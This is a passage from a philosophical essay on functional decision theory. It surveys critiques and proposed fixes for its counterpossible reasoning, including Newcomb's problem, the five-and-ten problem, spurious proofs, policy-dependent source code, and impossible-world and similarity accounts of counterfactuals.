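Applied strictly, this answer gives the wrong result in the cases FDT is most meant to get right. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma choose in separate rooms. If one room is red and the other blue, the twins no longer have the same observations. If each therefore holds the other's output fixed, then with the payoffs used earlier each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. To cooperate, they have to judge that the colour of the walls doesn't matter and let the two outputs change together. But Schwarz was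 asking which differences matter.

A reader commenting on Schwarz's post gave a case where this is hard. Three identical autopilots fly a plane by majority vote, many times a second. If one of them calculates the effects of its own command alone, every command seems equally good, because the other two outvote it. It would do better to suppose that all three commands change together. But the same program was issuing commands a moment ago, in almost the same circumstances. If those commands change as well, the plane would now be somewhere else, which contradicts the instruments.

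Schwarz discusses a version in which the autopilots vote on whether to divert. He supposes that if FDT now advised diverting, all three would have voted to divert in the past too. He suspects that FDT agents go wrong wherever the best act is finely tuned to the actual past and present, but would like a simple example to confirm this. A designer could draw a graph that links the three present commands and leaves earlier ones alone. But similarity of inputs wouldn't give her a reason to draw it that way. If each autopilot has its own sensors, its current reading may be closer to its own reading a moment ago than to the current readings of the other two.

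### A world with different arithmetic

MacAskill asks what the world would be like if 6288 + 1048, the sum in the two-calculators example, were not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he imagines a world radically unlike ours. Either mathematics as a whole is different there, or every mathematical statement is true, since everything follows from a contradiction. In both cases he expects a world without atoms, electrons or value. He thinks FDT agents imagine such worlds whenever they suppose that FDT had a different output.

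Such worlds would make the comparison useless. If each were worth $0, any output that actually leads to a gain would pass the test. If Fiona's function outputs "one box", she compares $990,000 with $0 and approves. If it outputs "two boxes", she compares $11,000 with $0 and also approves.

A defender can reply that Fiona need not imagine the closest complete world. For Yudkowsky and Soares, her hypothetical is only a tool built from her beliefs, and her graph can have an arrow from the sum to the calculators' displays and none to the electrons. Someone who uses impossible worlds can likewise pick one where the sum is different and the atoms are as they are. Both replies depend on separating the things that compute the sum from the things that merely conform to it. If someone pours 6288 marbles into a drum that already holds 1048, the number in the drum will match the sum as reliably as any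 display. If the number of marbles changes along with the sum in the hypothetical, it is hard to see why the electrons should stay as they are. If only the displays change, FDT's defenders need to explain why a calculator computes the sum and a drum of marbles doesn't.

### Which systems run the algorithm

The same question decides what an FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to run the agent's algorithm. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or by the agent's past behaviour, or might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour and expect the agent to take it. On the most natural interpretation, an FDT agent treats these as mere correlations and takes both boxes, so it takes one box only in a small minority of Newcomb problems. One could insist that the prediction still depends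 subjunctively on the agent's decision, but nobody can check this without an account of the conditionals, so MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory.

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied beneath MacAskill's essay that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He offers updateless decision theory (UDT) as a more concrete member. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to its initial probabilities, where a policy specifies an act for everything the agent might observe. Demski says that this is well defined for any single-player game that can be drawn as a tree of moves, but that it doesn't deal with several players or with uncertainty about logic. Whoever draws the tree specifies what each policy leads to, and so has already decided whether the prediction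 would change with the policy. UDT thus has a clear standard of success, but it gets the disputed conditionals from the description of the problem.

Demski also holds that the problems behind the indeterminacy affect FDT's rivals, including EDT, which runs into serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar charge against CDT, but Schwarz rejects it. He thinks that someone who wonders what would happen if she took one box is imagining a scenario in which her decision function outputs "one box", and that the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms involve nothing impossible. Even if Demski is right about EDT, FDT still lacks the probabilities it needs.

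MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols, and that FDT's advice depends on this arbitrary choice.

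Counting a match under any reading would create a different problem, because most accounts of computation map physical states to steps of a program, and such mappings are easy to find. MacAskill imagines that a process in the American economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposed that the algorithm gave a different output would then have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

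*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay from July 2026, discusses the calculators. It agrees with the critics that FDT's original formulation relies on counterpossible reasoning and on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms, and it treats both as flaws in the formulation. For the calculators, the essay requires only that a simple rule, "add or remove the minus sign", turn the outputs of one into the outputs of the other, whatever the sign means.

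A pragmatic FDT agent starts with the action that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision procedure up to relabelling, and estimates the probability p that a match is genuine. It departs from CDT only if acting on the match has a higher expected value. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent expects box B to be empty if there is no genuine match. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box when p is above 0.1%.

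MacAskill objected that if one turned a blind physical cause into a full predictor by tiny steps, FDT's advice would have to change at some arbitrary point. In the pragmatic version, the advice changes where one option's expected value overtakes the other's. The agent can also ignore the economy, because it considers only matches it can find and benefit from, and nobody has proposed a plausible match between the economy and anybody's brain.

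The essay also describes how an agent might gather evidence for a match, which Yudkowsky and Soares left open. The agent can compare source code or, if it can't see inside the other process, give it many different inputs and look for one on which the two outputs differ. The method is practical and tolerates a partial match, such as two negotiators who respond alike to a low offer and differ in everything else. However, the tests show only that two processes agree on the outputs they actually produce. The agent needs to know that they would still agree if its own output on this input were different, and the pragmatic version assumes this when it calculates the value of a match. The author acknowledges in a footnote that all but one of an agent's analyses start from a false premise, and that following that premise far enough leads to a contradiction.

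A few days earlier, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that there is no acceptable way to fill this gap. One way is to ask what the agent would expect if it *learned* that its function outputs "one box". But suppose a gene inclines people to take two boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that its function outputs "one box" would make the agent fairly confident that it lacks the gene, so it would take one box, although FDT's defenders want it to take both. A defender might then count only what the agent would learn about other algorithms. But an algorithm can check for the gene, or for the lesion in the smoking case, so the unwanted correlation would still count.

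Bentham's Bulldog also compares two predictors who always make the same prediction. The first checks for the gene, which matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The second simulates the agent, also with 99.9% accuracy, and errs in exactly the cases where the gene misleads. Each puts $3,000 in the first box if she predicts one-boxing, and the second box always holds $1,000. If the prediction changes with the agent's function, taking only the first box has an expected value of $2,997, and taking both has an expected value of $1,003. If it doesn't, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the first. So an FDT agent apparently takes both boxes when the predictor checks for the gene and one when the predictor simulates her. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that the method of prediction shouldn't matter when the predictions are always the same.

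A defender can say that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. If the simulation can never disagree with the gene, and the agent's decision can't alter the gene, then the decision can't alter the simulation's result either. This reply holds the gene fixed and gives up the link between the simulation and the agent's function. Keeping the link would mean saying that the agent would have had a different gene if its output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares would surely hold the gene fixed, since they hold the lesion fixed when Fiona decides whether to smoke. But a simulation is also their standard example of something that changes with the function's output, and in this case the two commitments conflict.

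## Supposing a different algorithm instead

The agent may not need to suppose anything impossible. Schwarz suggests that Fiona could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem". If she is going to take one box, this is false, but someone in her position could have been that kind of agent. Such an agent might not follow FDT, and Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain that it follows FDT and stays certain whatever it supposes. Schwarz guesses they have a reason, but they don't give one. Without this assumption, Fiona wouldn't need to consider worlds where arithmetic is different.

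### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

Kocurek makes the suggestion precise by distinguishing two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". The phrase can name the function that the agent actually has, which he writes δ, or it can pick out whichever function the agent has at each possible world, which he writes δ̂. "If the president were taller" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can be about the person who is now president or about whoever would hold the office. If δ picks one box, then on the fixed-function reading "the agent's algorithm picks both boxes" is a claim about δ that could not have been true. On the variable-function reading, the claim is true at any world where the agent has a function that picks both boxes, and there are many such worlds.

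The two readings give the same values in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines the agent's function. On the fixed-function reading, Fiona supposes that δ itself picks both boxes. The predictor examined δ, so box B is probably empty and taking both boxes is worth $11,000, as before. On the variable-function reading, she supposes that she has a different function, δ′, which picks both boxes. In that case the predictor examined δ′, so taking both boxes is again worth $11,000. Taking one box is worth $990,000 on either reading.

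Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea because they took the predictor to model δ, the agent's actual function. If the agent then imagines running a different function δ′, the prediction changes only if δ behaves like δ′, which is impossible. On Kocurek's reading, the predictor models whatever function the agent has at the world in question, so the prediction can change while δ stays the same.

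But the variable-function reading recommends taking one box only if Fiona supposes that she had the other function before the predictor examined her. People usually evaluate a counterfactual by holding the past fixed until shortly before the supposed event. If Fiona had acquired δ′ a minute before choosing, the predictor would already have examined δ and filled the box, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more, as CDT says. Schwarz's phrase "the kind of agent who" suggests a lasting trait, which she would already have had when the predictor examined her.

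### When the readings coincide

The two readings come to the same thing if the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

```
P( δ̂ = δ || δ̂ is highest at a )  =  1
P( δ̂ = δ || δ is highest at a )  =  1
```

In words, the agent is certain that it would still have its actual function, δ, under either of two suppositions. The first, V, is that its function, whichever that is, picks a. The second, F, is that δ picks a. Supposing V, the agent is certain that its function is δ and picks a, so it is certain of F. Supposing F, it is certain of V for the same reason. Kocurek assumes that if two suppositions each make the other certain, every other statement has the same probability under both. V and F are then interchangeable, and the agent is again supposing something impossible.

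Most people don't meet the condition, because they don't know which function describes their decisions and can't be sure that they would keep it. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who learned her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. The most important exception is a program that can read its own source code, since FDT was designed with such programs in mind. The condition also conflicts with Daniel Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world.

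Reading its own code doesn't by itself commit a program to the condition. The condition concerns what the program would keep when it supposes something, and a woman who knows that her car is red can still suppose that it were blue. If a program may likewise suppose something it knows is false, it can suppose that it had different code. Kocurek claims only that the condition may be more reasonable for programs that read their own code. A program that rejects the condition still has to settle which other code to suppose.

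### Which other code?

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that reads its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. The robot wants to say that it could have taken Y, but then A would have returned Y, which is impossible. Taylor thinks the robot is wrong about what to hold fixed. A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to an action, and one program can't produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would not have read that its code was A.

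Taylor calls this view policy-dependent source code. It gives up the usual assumption that what an agent has observed so far depends only on its earlier actions. If the robot reads B in the supposed case, its programmers must have written B, so something before that must have been different too, such as a random event or the initial conditions of the universe. But the supposition involves no contradiction, and Taylor argues that it stops spurious proofs from being a threat. Such a proof shows that code A doesn't take the ten dollars. An agent that supposes it takes them also supposes it has different code, so the proof doesn't apply. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule, a safeguard that makes an agent do the opposite as soon as it proves what it will do.

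But countless programs would return Y, and Taylor admits that her proposal doesn't determine which one the robot should suppose. She says the choice makes no difference in most decision problems, but that the gap is still a theoretical problem.

One candidate, from a reader's comment on Taylor's post, is a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. This works well for Alice and Bob, because a patch that affects only Alice's problem leaves Bob's choice alone, so she takes the $10. But someone has to decide what counts as "this situation". With the three autopilots, a patch for one autopilot's exact sensor reading leaves the other two voting as before, while a patch for all similar readings also changes the commands the autopilots gave a moment ago.

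Taylor adds that many such patches are "stupid", and that an agent could be punished for having one in some decision problem. The agent would then avoid an option because of the patch, not because of what the option leads to. It would be like the agent that never takes the right-hand path because it expects to be insane if it does.

The other natural candidate is the code that the agent would most probably have had if it took Y. Demski argues in a comment on the post that this could badly mislead the agent. Suppose that it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and that going left always pays 10. Its code has learned to go left, so code that goes right would have to do so despite the same history. Worlds where anyone writes such code may be strange in other ways too, and perhaps going right usually pays 100 there. The agent would then go right, although that pays 5 in the real world.

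Demski also describes how this could keep happening. He considers a series of programs in which the Nth goes left unless at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If one in ten of the worlds with such programs is far better than the real one, then by about the tenth program the agent will find one in a very attractive world. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to a tenth, that program would go right, so the agent does too, hoping that it is that program. It therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski concedes that he is playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

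Taylor replies that the fixed-function supposition is even stranger. If a program built to maximise some quantity goes right, then either going right maximises that quantity, or the program is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. The fixed-function supposition requires the first, and she finds the other two easier to imagine. She accepts that supposing either of these may bring in unwanted differences, as in the smoking lesion case, and she expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. This is a serious problem for a defender of FDT, because FDT is supposed to improve on EDT in that case.

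### Whether the copies change too

Even in the simple five-and-ten problem, supposing that the agent has different code leaves open whether copies of that code change too. The program U runs the agent's code, A, and pays out whatever A picks. Say that A returns 5, and the agent supposes that its own code were A′, which returns 10. If U still runs A, it pays 5, and the agent sees no gain from taking the ten. If U runs A′ instead, it pays 10. A programmer who knows that U is meant to run the agent's code will suppose that U runs A′, but the agent has to work this out from U's code, which contains a copy of A.

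The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs raises the same question. Suppose the second program is a copy of the first and the payoffs are the same as before. If the agent's programmers had written something else before anyone made the copy, both programs would be different, so the agent compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. Now suppose two programmers who never met happened to write the same program. If the first had written something else, the second program would have been unaffected, so the agent calculates that defecting gains it 1 whatever the other program does. This comparison contains no contradiction, because a defecting program could have faced this opponent. But two programs that reason this way both defect and get 1 each.

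FDT is meant to recommend cooperation in both cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises it as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances" of the agent's algorithm. Like the calculators on different sides of the universe, these instances need not share a history. Kocurek's variable function, by contrast, belongs to one agent.

Schwarz thinks that counting every instance leads to bad advice. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Let a happy life be worth 10, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0, and let the father's choice match FDT's advice with probability 0.9.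 Under FDT, having children is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and not having them is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the man supposes only that he were a different kind of agent, his father's choice stays fixed, and he compares 2 for having children with 10 for not having them.

Many readers will prefer the second answer here and also want the two unconnected programs to cooperate. But the cases are relevantly alike, because in both, someone else follows the same theory and makes a choice that affects the agent but that the agent's own code could not have influenced. Supposing a change only in one's own code gives the sensible answer to Procreation but loses the cooperation, while supposing a change in every instance does the reverse.

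*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* holds that decision theory is about which source code a single agent should run, and that FDT amounts to using CDT to choose that code before the game. On this view, a prediction depends on the agent if it rests on a correlation that the choice of code can't break. A prediction based on how the same code behaved in earlier games therefore counts, but one based on eye colour doesn't, because a designer can write code that takes both boxes whatever the agent's eye colour.

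The first comment on the post objects that an agent never chooses its algorithm. Its code is fixed, and it chooses what that code outputs. The commenter gives the example of Alpha, a being who rewards only agents whose code is to pick the first option in alphabetical order, and punishes agents that make the same choice by any other computation. Someone choosing code would choose the alphabetical rule, which the commenter agrees would be the most useful code to have but calls irrational. Changing the code can therefore change the payoff even when the output stays the same. A variable-function supposition would have to exclude such effects to answer FDT's question.

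Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes a way to change every instance of an algorithm without supposing anything impossible. Suppose a function f returns a on input x, and the agent wants to know what would happen if f returned b. Leong would find another function, f′, that returns b on x and is otherwise similar to f, and substitute it for f in every process that subjunctively depends on f. Predictors and unconnected copies then change together. Arithmetic stays the same, so MacAskill's worry about the electrons doesn't arise.

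But Leong doesn't specify how f′ must resemble f, and the construction requires a list of the dependent processes, which he thinks can vary with what an agent knows. Suppose a predictor knows that each of two people will pick red if she is told either that the other will pick red or that the other will make the same choice as her. If they are told different things, the one who hears the first message treats the other's choice as fixed, while the one who hears the second treats it as changing with her own.

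### Setting aside what the agent knows

A program that can predict its own choice has another difficulty, because only one action is consistent with everything it knows. Leong proposes that it set aside some of that knowledge until several actions are consistent with the rest. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. The expected value is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so the agent takes the ten. The agent never uses the fact that it is a maximiser, so it can't prove anything about what a maximiser would do.

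The agent may also have to set aside its observations. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor never errs. An agent that sees $1,000,000 in box B must be about to leave the $1,000, so it has nothing left to decide. If it sets aside what it sees, two kinds of agent are possible, one that takes only a full box B and gets $1,000,000, and one that finds B empty and gets $1,000. Leong points out that the predictor must also predict what a two-boxer would do on seeing B full, which no two-boxer can ever see. He suggests that the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents the impossible scene.

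Forgetting too much can leave an option without a definite value. Leong adds a second choice to the same problem, in which an agent that took one box chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent that took both chooses between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets how it makes decisions, taking both boxes might be worth $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong therefore compares complete policies that cover the box choice and both later choices. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

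Leong says the remaining task is to know which information to erase so that the alternatives are perfectly consistent. But consistency doesn't always determine what to erase. In the smoking lesion case, Fiona could compare all the agents she might be. Most of those who smoke have the lesion, so she would refrain. If she instead compared only agents who are alike in whether they have the lesion, she would smoke. Both comparisons are consistent, but FDT's defenders want the second.

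## Ranking impossible worlds or reinterpretations by similarity

The agent could also rank, by similarity, the impossible worlds where its supposition is true. Williamson grants that this might keep the standard account of counterfactuals while dropping the vacuity thesis. Whether the program is right to take the five dollars would then depend on what U pays at the closest world where A() is 10.

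### Impossible worlds close to ours

Nolan (1997) gave the proposal its modern form in *Impossible Worlds*. He holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. Logic can stay classical, because impossible worlds matter only when someone evaluates a conditional. He keeps the closest-worlds rule but extends it to impossible worlds. He puts the "explosion" world, where every proposition is true, very far from ours. A world exactly like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much nearer.

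On this view, supposing something impossible need not change much else. Nolan's example is the axiom of foundation, which rules out sets that contain themselves. If it were false, there would be sets of a kind it forbids, but 1 would still not equal 2. He also sees little reason to think that the price of eggs would be very different if some rival to the correct logic were true. If he is right, MacAskill was wrong to expect a world without electrons whenever an agent supposes that its function had a different output.

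However, reasoning from an impossible supposition becomes less secure, because a statement can be true at an impossible world while its logical consequences are false there. Nolan considers someone who would become rich if she proved that π was rational. It seems to follow that she would own more than five dollars. Logic doesn't guarantee this, but he thinks the inference is rationally justified, because logic holds at the nearest worlds where she proves it, apart from an isolated exception. The five-and-ten agent could reason similarly. If A() were 10, U's code would still specify a payment of 10 in that case, so U would pay 10.

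*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal model in which some counterpossibles are false. For each sentence X, a relation links a world to the worlds where X holds and other things are equal. At possible worlds, the truth of "P and Q" depends on the truth of P and of Q in the usual way, but at impossible worlds the model assigns each sentence a truth value directly. There is therefore a world where A() is 10, U's code is unchanged, and U pays nothing, and only the relation can exclude it. The formal system in Kocurek's *Hyperlogic* similarly uses a function that selects the closest worlds, and he notes that even simple constraints on that function are controversial when the supposition is logically impossible.

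The model also leaves open whether copies of a program change together. Berto and colleagues allow that swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a counterfactual is true. For example, if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, but if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, modern logic would be mistaken instead. So if U runs a program called B that is the same program as A, supposing that A() is 10 doesn't guarantee that B() is 10. Whether it is depends on which worlds are closest.

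### Nolan's condition

Nolan suggests that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is, a general constraint on the ranking that he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. It explains why someone who says that she couldn't walk if she had no legs can ignore worlds where she both has legs and lacks them. Berto and colleagues show that the condition also preserves the ordinary logic of counterfactuals whenever the supposition is possible.

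The condition's implications for "if A() were 10" depend on what "A" refers to. If it names the agent's actual program, which returns 5, the supposition holds at no possible world. The condition doesn't help here, because it only ranks possible worlds as closer than impossible ones, and the agent needs to compare impossible worlds with each other. If "A" refers to whatever program the agent runs, the supposition holds at some possible worlds, and the agent must use the closest of those. The agent has different code in those worlds, which raises all the difficulties of choosing which code. A supposition about what the machine prints also holds at some possible worlds, including those where a cosmic ray hits the circuit.

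This explains why Nolan's condition conflicts with Kocurek's Counterfactual Robustness, which requires an agent to be certain that it would keep its actual function, δ, if its function picked something else. The agent could have had a function that picks the ten, so under Nolan's condition only possible worlds count when we suppose that its function picks the ten. But δ picks the five at every possible world, so the agent has a different function at all the worlds that count. Nolan's condition gives keeping δ probability 0, while Robustness requires probability 1. A program that would keep its code under every supposition must therefore treat some impossible worlds as closer than some possible ones.

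Nolan offers the condition only as a conjecture about how people judge similarity. He imagines that experts come to prefer intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical laws, and that it leads to breakthroughs in many fields. It might seem right to say that if this happened, intuitionistic logic would turn out to be correct. But if classical logic is in fact correct, the condition makes that conditional false, because there are possible worlds where the experts change their minds and classical logic still holds.

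The condition also treats the agent's two options differently. If A will return 5, then "A() = 5" is true at every possible world, so the agent gets the right payoff from possible worlds alone, but for "A() = 10" it has to use impossible worlds. While deliberating, the agent doesn't know which option is impossible, so it can't use the condition to decide which kind of world to consult.

### Three worlds where A() is 10

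Few philosophers have tried to say in detail what makes one impossible world closer than another. Brogaard and Salerno (2013), in *Remarks on counterpossibles*, develop such an account, but *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* derives a counterintuitive result from it. The five-and-ten problem shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that A returns 5, and take three impossible worlds where A() is 10:

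- At the payout world, U pays 10, as its code says it should. Nothing else outside A changes.
- At the zero world, U pays 0. PA's spurious theorem, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", is therefore still true, and U fails to follow its own code.
- At the explosion world, every sentence is true, so U pays 0, 10 and a million.

One natural ranking treats the world with the fewest changed facts as the closest. A's output changes at all three worlds. At the payout world, U's payout also changes, for two changes in all. At the zero world, those two facts change and U also breaks the rule in its code, for three. At the explosion world, every falsehood becomes true. The payout world is therefore the closest, so on this ranking taking the ten would be worth 10 and A would be wrong to take the five.

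Another natural ranking puts the world that keeps the most theorems first. Because A returns 5, PA proves that A() is not 10. It therefore proves both "if A() = 10, then S" and "if A() = 10, then not S" for every sentence S. A world where A() is 10 and no sentence is both true and false can keep only one theorem of each pair. The payout world keeps "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", and the zero world keeps "if A() = 10, then U() is not 10". For every theorem that holds at one of these worlds and fails at the other, there is a theorem that does the reverse, so counting theorems can't rank either world above the other. The explosion world ranks first because everything is true there, including all the theorems, so the agent gets the same answers as under the vacuity thesis.

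An agent with limited computing power can count only the theorems it has proved. Slepnev's trick of adding a long, pointless computation to the branch that pays 10 can put the sensible proof out of reach while the spurious proof stays short. If the agent has found only the spurious theorem, the zero world keeps everything it has proved about taking the ten, and the payout world doesn't. The zero world is then closer, taking the ten is worth 0, and the agent takes the five. (Giving more weight to theorems with shorter proofs would not help here, because the spurious proof is the shorter one.)

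The ranking by changed facts gave the right answer only because the list didn't include a fourth world, where A() is 10 and U still pays 5. That world has two changes, A's output and the violation of U's rule, so it ties with the payout world, and the ranking doesn't settle whether taking the ten is worth 5 or 10. The payout world is closer only if breaking a rule counts as a bigger change than changing an output. If the agent counts only changes in what programs return, the fourth world has one change and is the closest.

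| What the agent counts | Closest world where A() is 10 | Value of taking the ten | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed outputs and broken rules, equally | payout world, tied with the world where U still pays 5 | 10 or 5 | the ten or neither |
| The same, with broken rules counting for more | payout world | 10 | the ten |
| Changed outputs only | U still pays 5 | 5 | neither |
| All theorems of PA kept | explosion world | every number | no answer |
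| Theorems kept, of those the agent has proved | zero world | 0 | the five |

Counting only outputs favours worlds where the impossibility has few effects, as do Nolan's examples. Hobbes's secret success affects nobody else, so the sick children don't care. But the agent needs its supposition to affect U and not the price of eggs. In Newcomb's problem, a ranking that favours fewer effects would leave the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more than taking one.

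An agent could use any ranking that gives a single best option and never notice a mistake. If it uses the ranking in the last row, it takes the five and never sees what U returns for the ten. The spurious theorem and all the other theorems used in the ranking stay true.

### Changing what the words mean

In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak doubt that anyone really supposes a logical impossibility. They start from the fact that people describe imaginary situations in their own language. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. If people had used the names for two different objects, the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would have been false as they used it, but Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus.

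The same holds for logical words such as "not" and "and". The Liar sentence says of itself that it is not true. The claim that the moon would be made of green cheese if the Liar sentence were both true and not true seems false. But it becomes hard to deny if the speaker adds that she means "and" and "not" in the classical sense, in which everything follows from a contradiction. Kocurek and Jerzak conclude that a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part has a nontrivial truth value only when the supposition changes the meaning of the logical words. The supposition is coherent under the new meanings. They suggest extending this account to all counterpossibles.

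Kocurek applies the idea to functional decision theory (FDT). To judge a counterpossible, the agent looks for pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the "then" part is also true at those pairs. This explains how anyone could know a counterpossible, since people can consider other meanings for a word. The agent also doesn't have to describe a world where arithmetic is different.

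There are many ways to make "A() = 10" true by changing the meaning of its symbols. One is to let "A" name a program that is like the agent's but returns 10, and to use the new meaning in the description of U as well, so that U pays 10. Another is to let "A" name the new program only when the agent refers to itself, and to leave the copy inside U unchanged, so that U pays 5. A third is to let "10" name the number five. Then "A() = 10" and "U() = 10" are both true without any change to a program, but U still pays five dollars. Most people would not take the third seriously, but the choice between the first two depends on the old question of whether the agent's copies change too.

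Kocurek and Jerzak prove that the reinterpretation approach gives the same logic as impossible worlds for simple conditionals, those built from whole sentences with "not", "and", "or" and the counterfactual "if". The two approaches differ only in more powerful languages. The five-and-ten agent uses simple conditionals, so changing the meanings of words gives it no new rule of inference for working out U's payment. Kocurek concedes that only a few reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so the agent needs to rank reinterpretations much as it needed to rank worlds.

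### Is "most similar" the right test anywhere?

Extending the similarity account to impossible suppositions is difficult, but the philosopher Alan Hájek thinks the account fails even for ordinary counterfactuals. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), he argues against both "most" and "similar" in the phrase "most similar worlds".

Considering only the most similar worlds makes some implausibly specific conditionals true. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin. Because Stalnaker's theory has no ties, either "if it had been tossed, it would have landed heads" or "if it had been tossed, it would have landed tails" must be true. Lewis's theory avoids this by allowing ties, but it has a similar problem with heights. Suppose worlds are more similar to ours the closer a man's height is to his actual height, which is below 7 feet. Then if he were over 7 feet tall, he would be less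 than 7 feet and 1 inch. He would also be less than 7 feet and half an inch, less than 7 feet and a third of an inch, and so on for ever smaller fractions. Together these conditionals rule out every height over 7 feet.

A similar problem arises for a deterministic agent. A's output is the last step of a long calculation, and an error at that step may disturb fewer facts than an earlier one. If so, the closest world where A() is 10 is one where only the last step goes wrong. The conditional "if A() were 10, its last step would have gone wrong" would then be true, even though the supposition leaves open where the error occurs. This could affect the payoff, because a predictor who copies every step except the last, and works out the last one correctly, would still predict 5 at that world.

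Hájek also objects to the appeal to similarity. If similarity means ordinary resemblance, the theory faces well-known counterexamples. If it means some ordering that the theory leaves unspecified, it is a black box. This is a bigger problem for a programmer than for a philosopher, because the program has to contain the ordering. Hájek further argues that the most similar worlds can be very improbable given the antecedent. An agent that compares expected payoffs might therefore choose an option for the sake of an outcome that would rarely follow.

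He proposes to replace similarity with conditional chances, roughly the chance of the consequent given the antecedent. This works well for the coin, which would have had an even chance of landing heads. But a fixed program has zero chance of returning anything other than its actual output. If a conditional chance is one chance divided by another, conditioning on a different output gives 0/0, as it did with ordinary conditional probability.

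### The context of an agent alone with its code

The usual reply to complaints about similarity is that context determines which respects of similarity count. Lewis called the truth conditions of counterfactuals "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". Berto and colleagues use this to explain how mathematicians can reason from impossible suppositions. In a proof that there is no largest prime, everyone holds ordinary arithmetic fixed, so it is right to say that if there were a largest prime, some number would be both prime and composite. In a discussion of finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers, people no longer hold fixed that every number has a successor, so it can be right to say that if there were a largest number, there would be a largest prime.

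They also discuss a pupil who answers 11 when asked what 5 + 7 is. If 5 + 7 were 13, he would presumably still have been wrong. But Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so the pupil's number of right answers, 0, would be 1. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument has to hold much more fixed. The verdict that he was wrong needs only the question, his answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also needs the rules for how a sum changes when one of its terms does, and someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has reason to give those up.

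The reply applies well to the five-and-ten problem. Holding fixed U's payout rule is enough to conclude that U would pay 10 if A() were 10. The spurious conclusion that U would pay 0 also depends on how A makes its choice, because PA derives it from A's code. Anyone who asks what would happen if A chose differently has good reason not to hold fixed the way A chooses. So in the context of that question, U would pay 10. This seems the best answer a similarity account can give, and it doesn't depend on which proofs are short.

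A human reader supplies this context because she understands the question. She knows that U is the environment and A is the agent, and that someone wants advice about A's choice. An agent alone with its code has only the text of the two programs, an instruction to get the most money, and whatever it has proved so far. If it holds fixed what it has proved, it may hold fixed the spurious theorem. If it holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on its choice, it needs to know what depends on its choice, which it was hoping to learn from the counterfactual. (A graph of dependences could supply this, but then the graph would be doing the work.)

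A programmer can give the agent a rule, such as "hold the environment fixed and let your own code vary". But the rule leaves open whether the copy of A inside U belongs to the environment or to the agent, and U's payment depends on which it is. The programmer can settle this in advance only for environments she has thought about.

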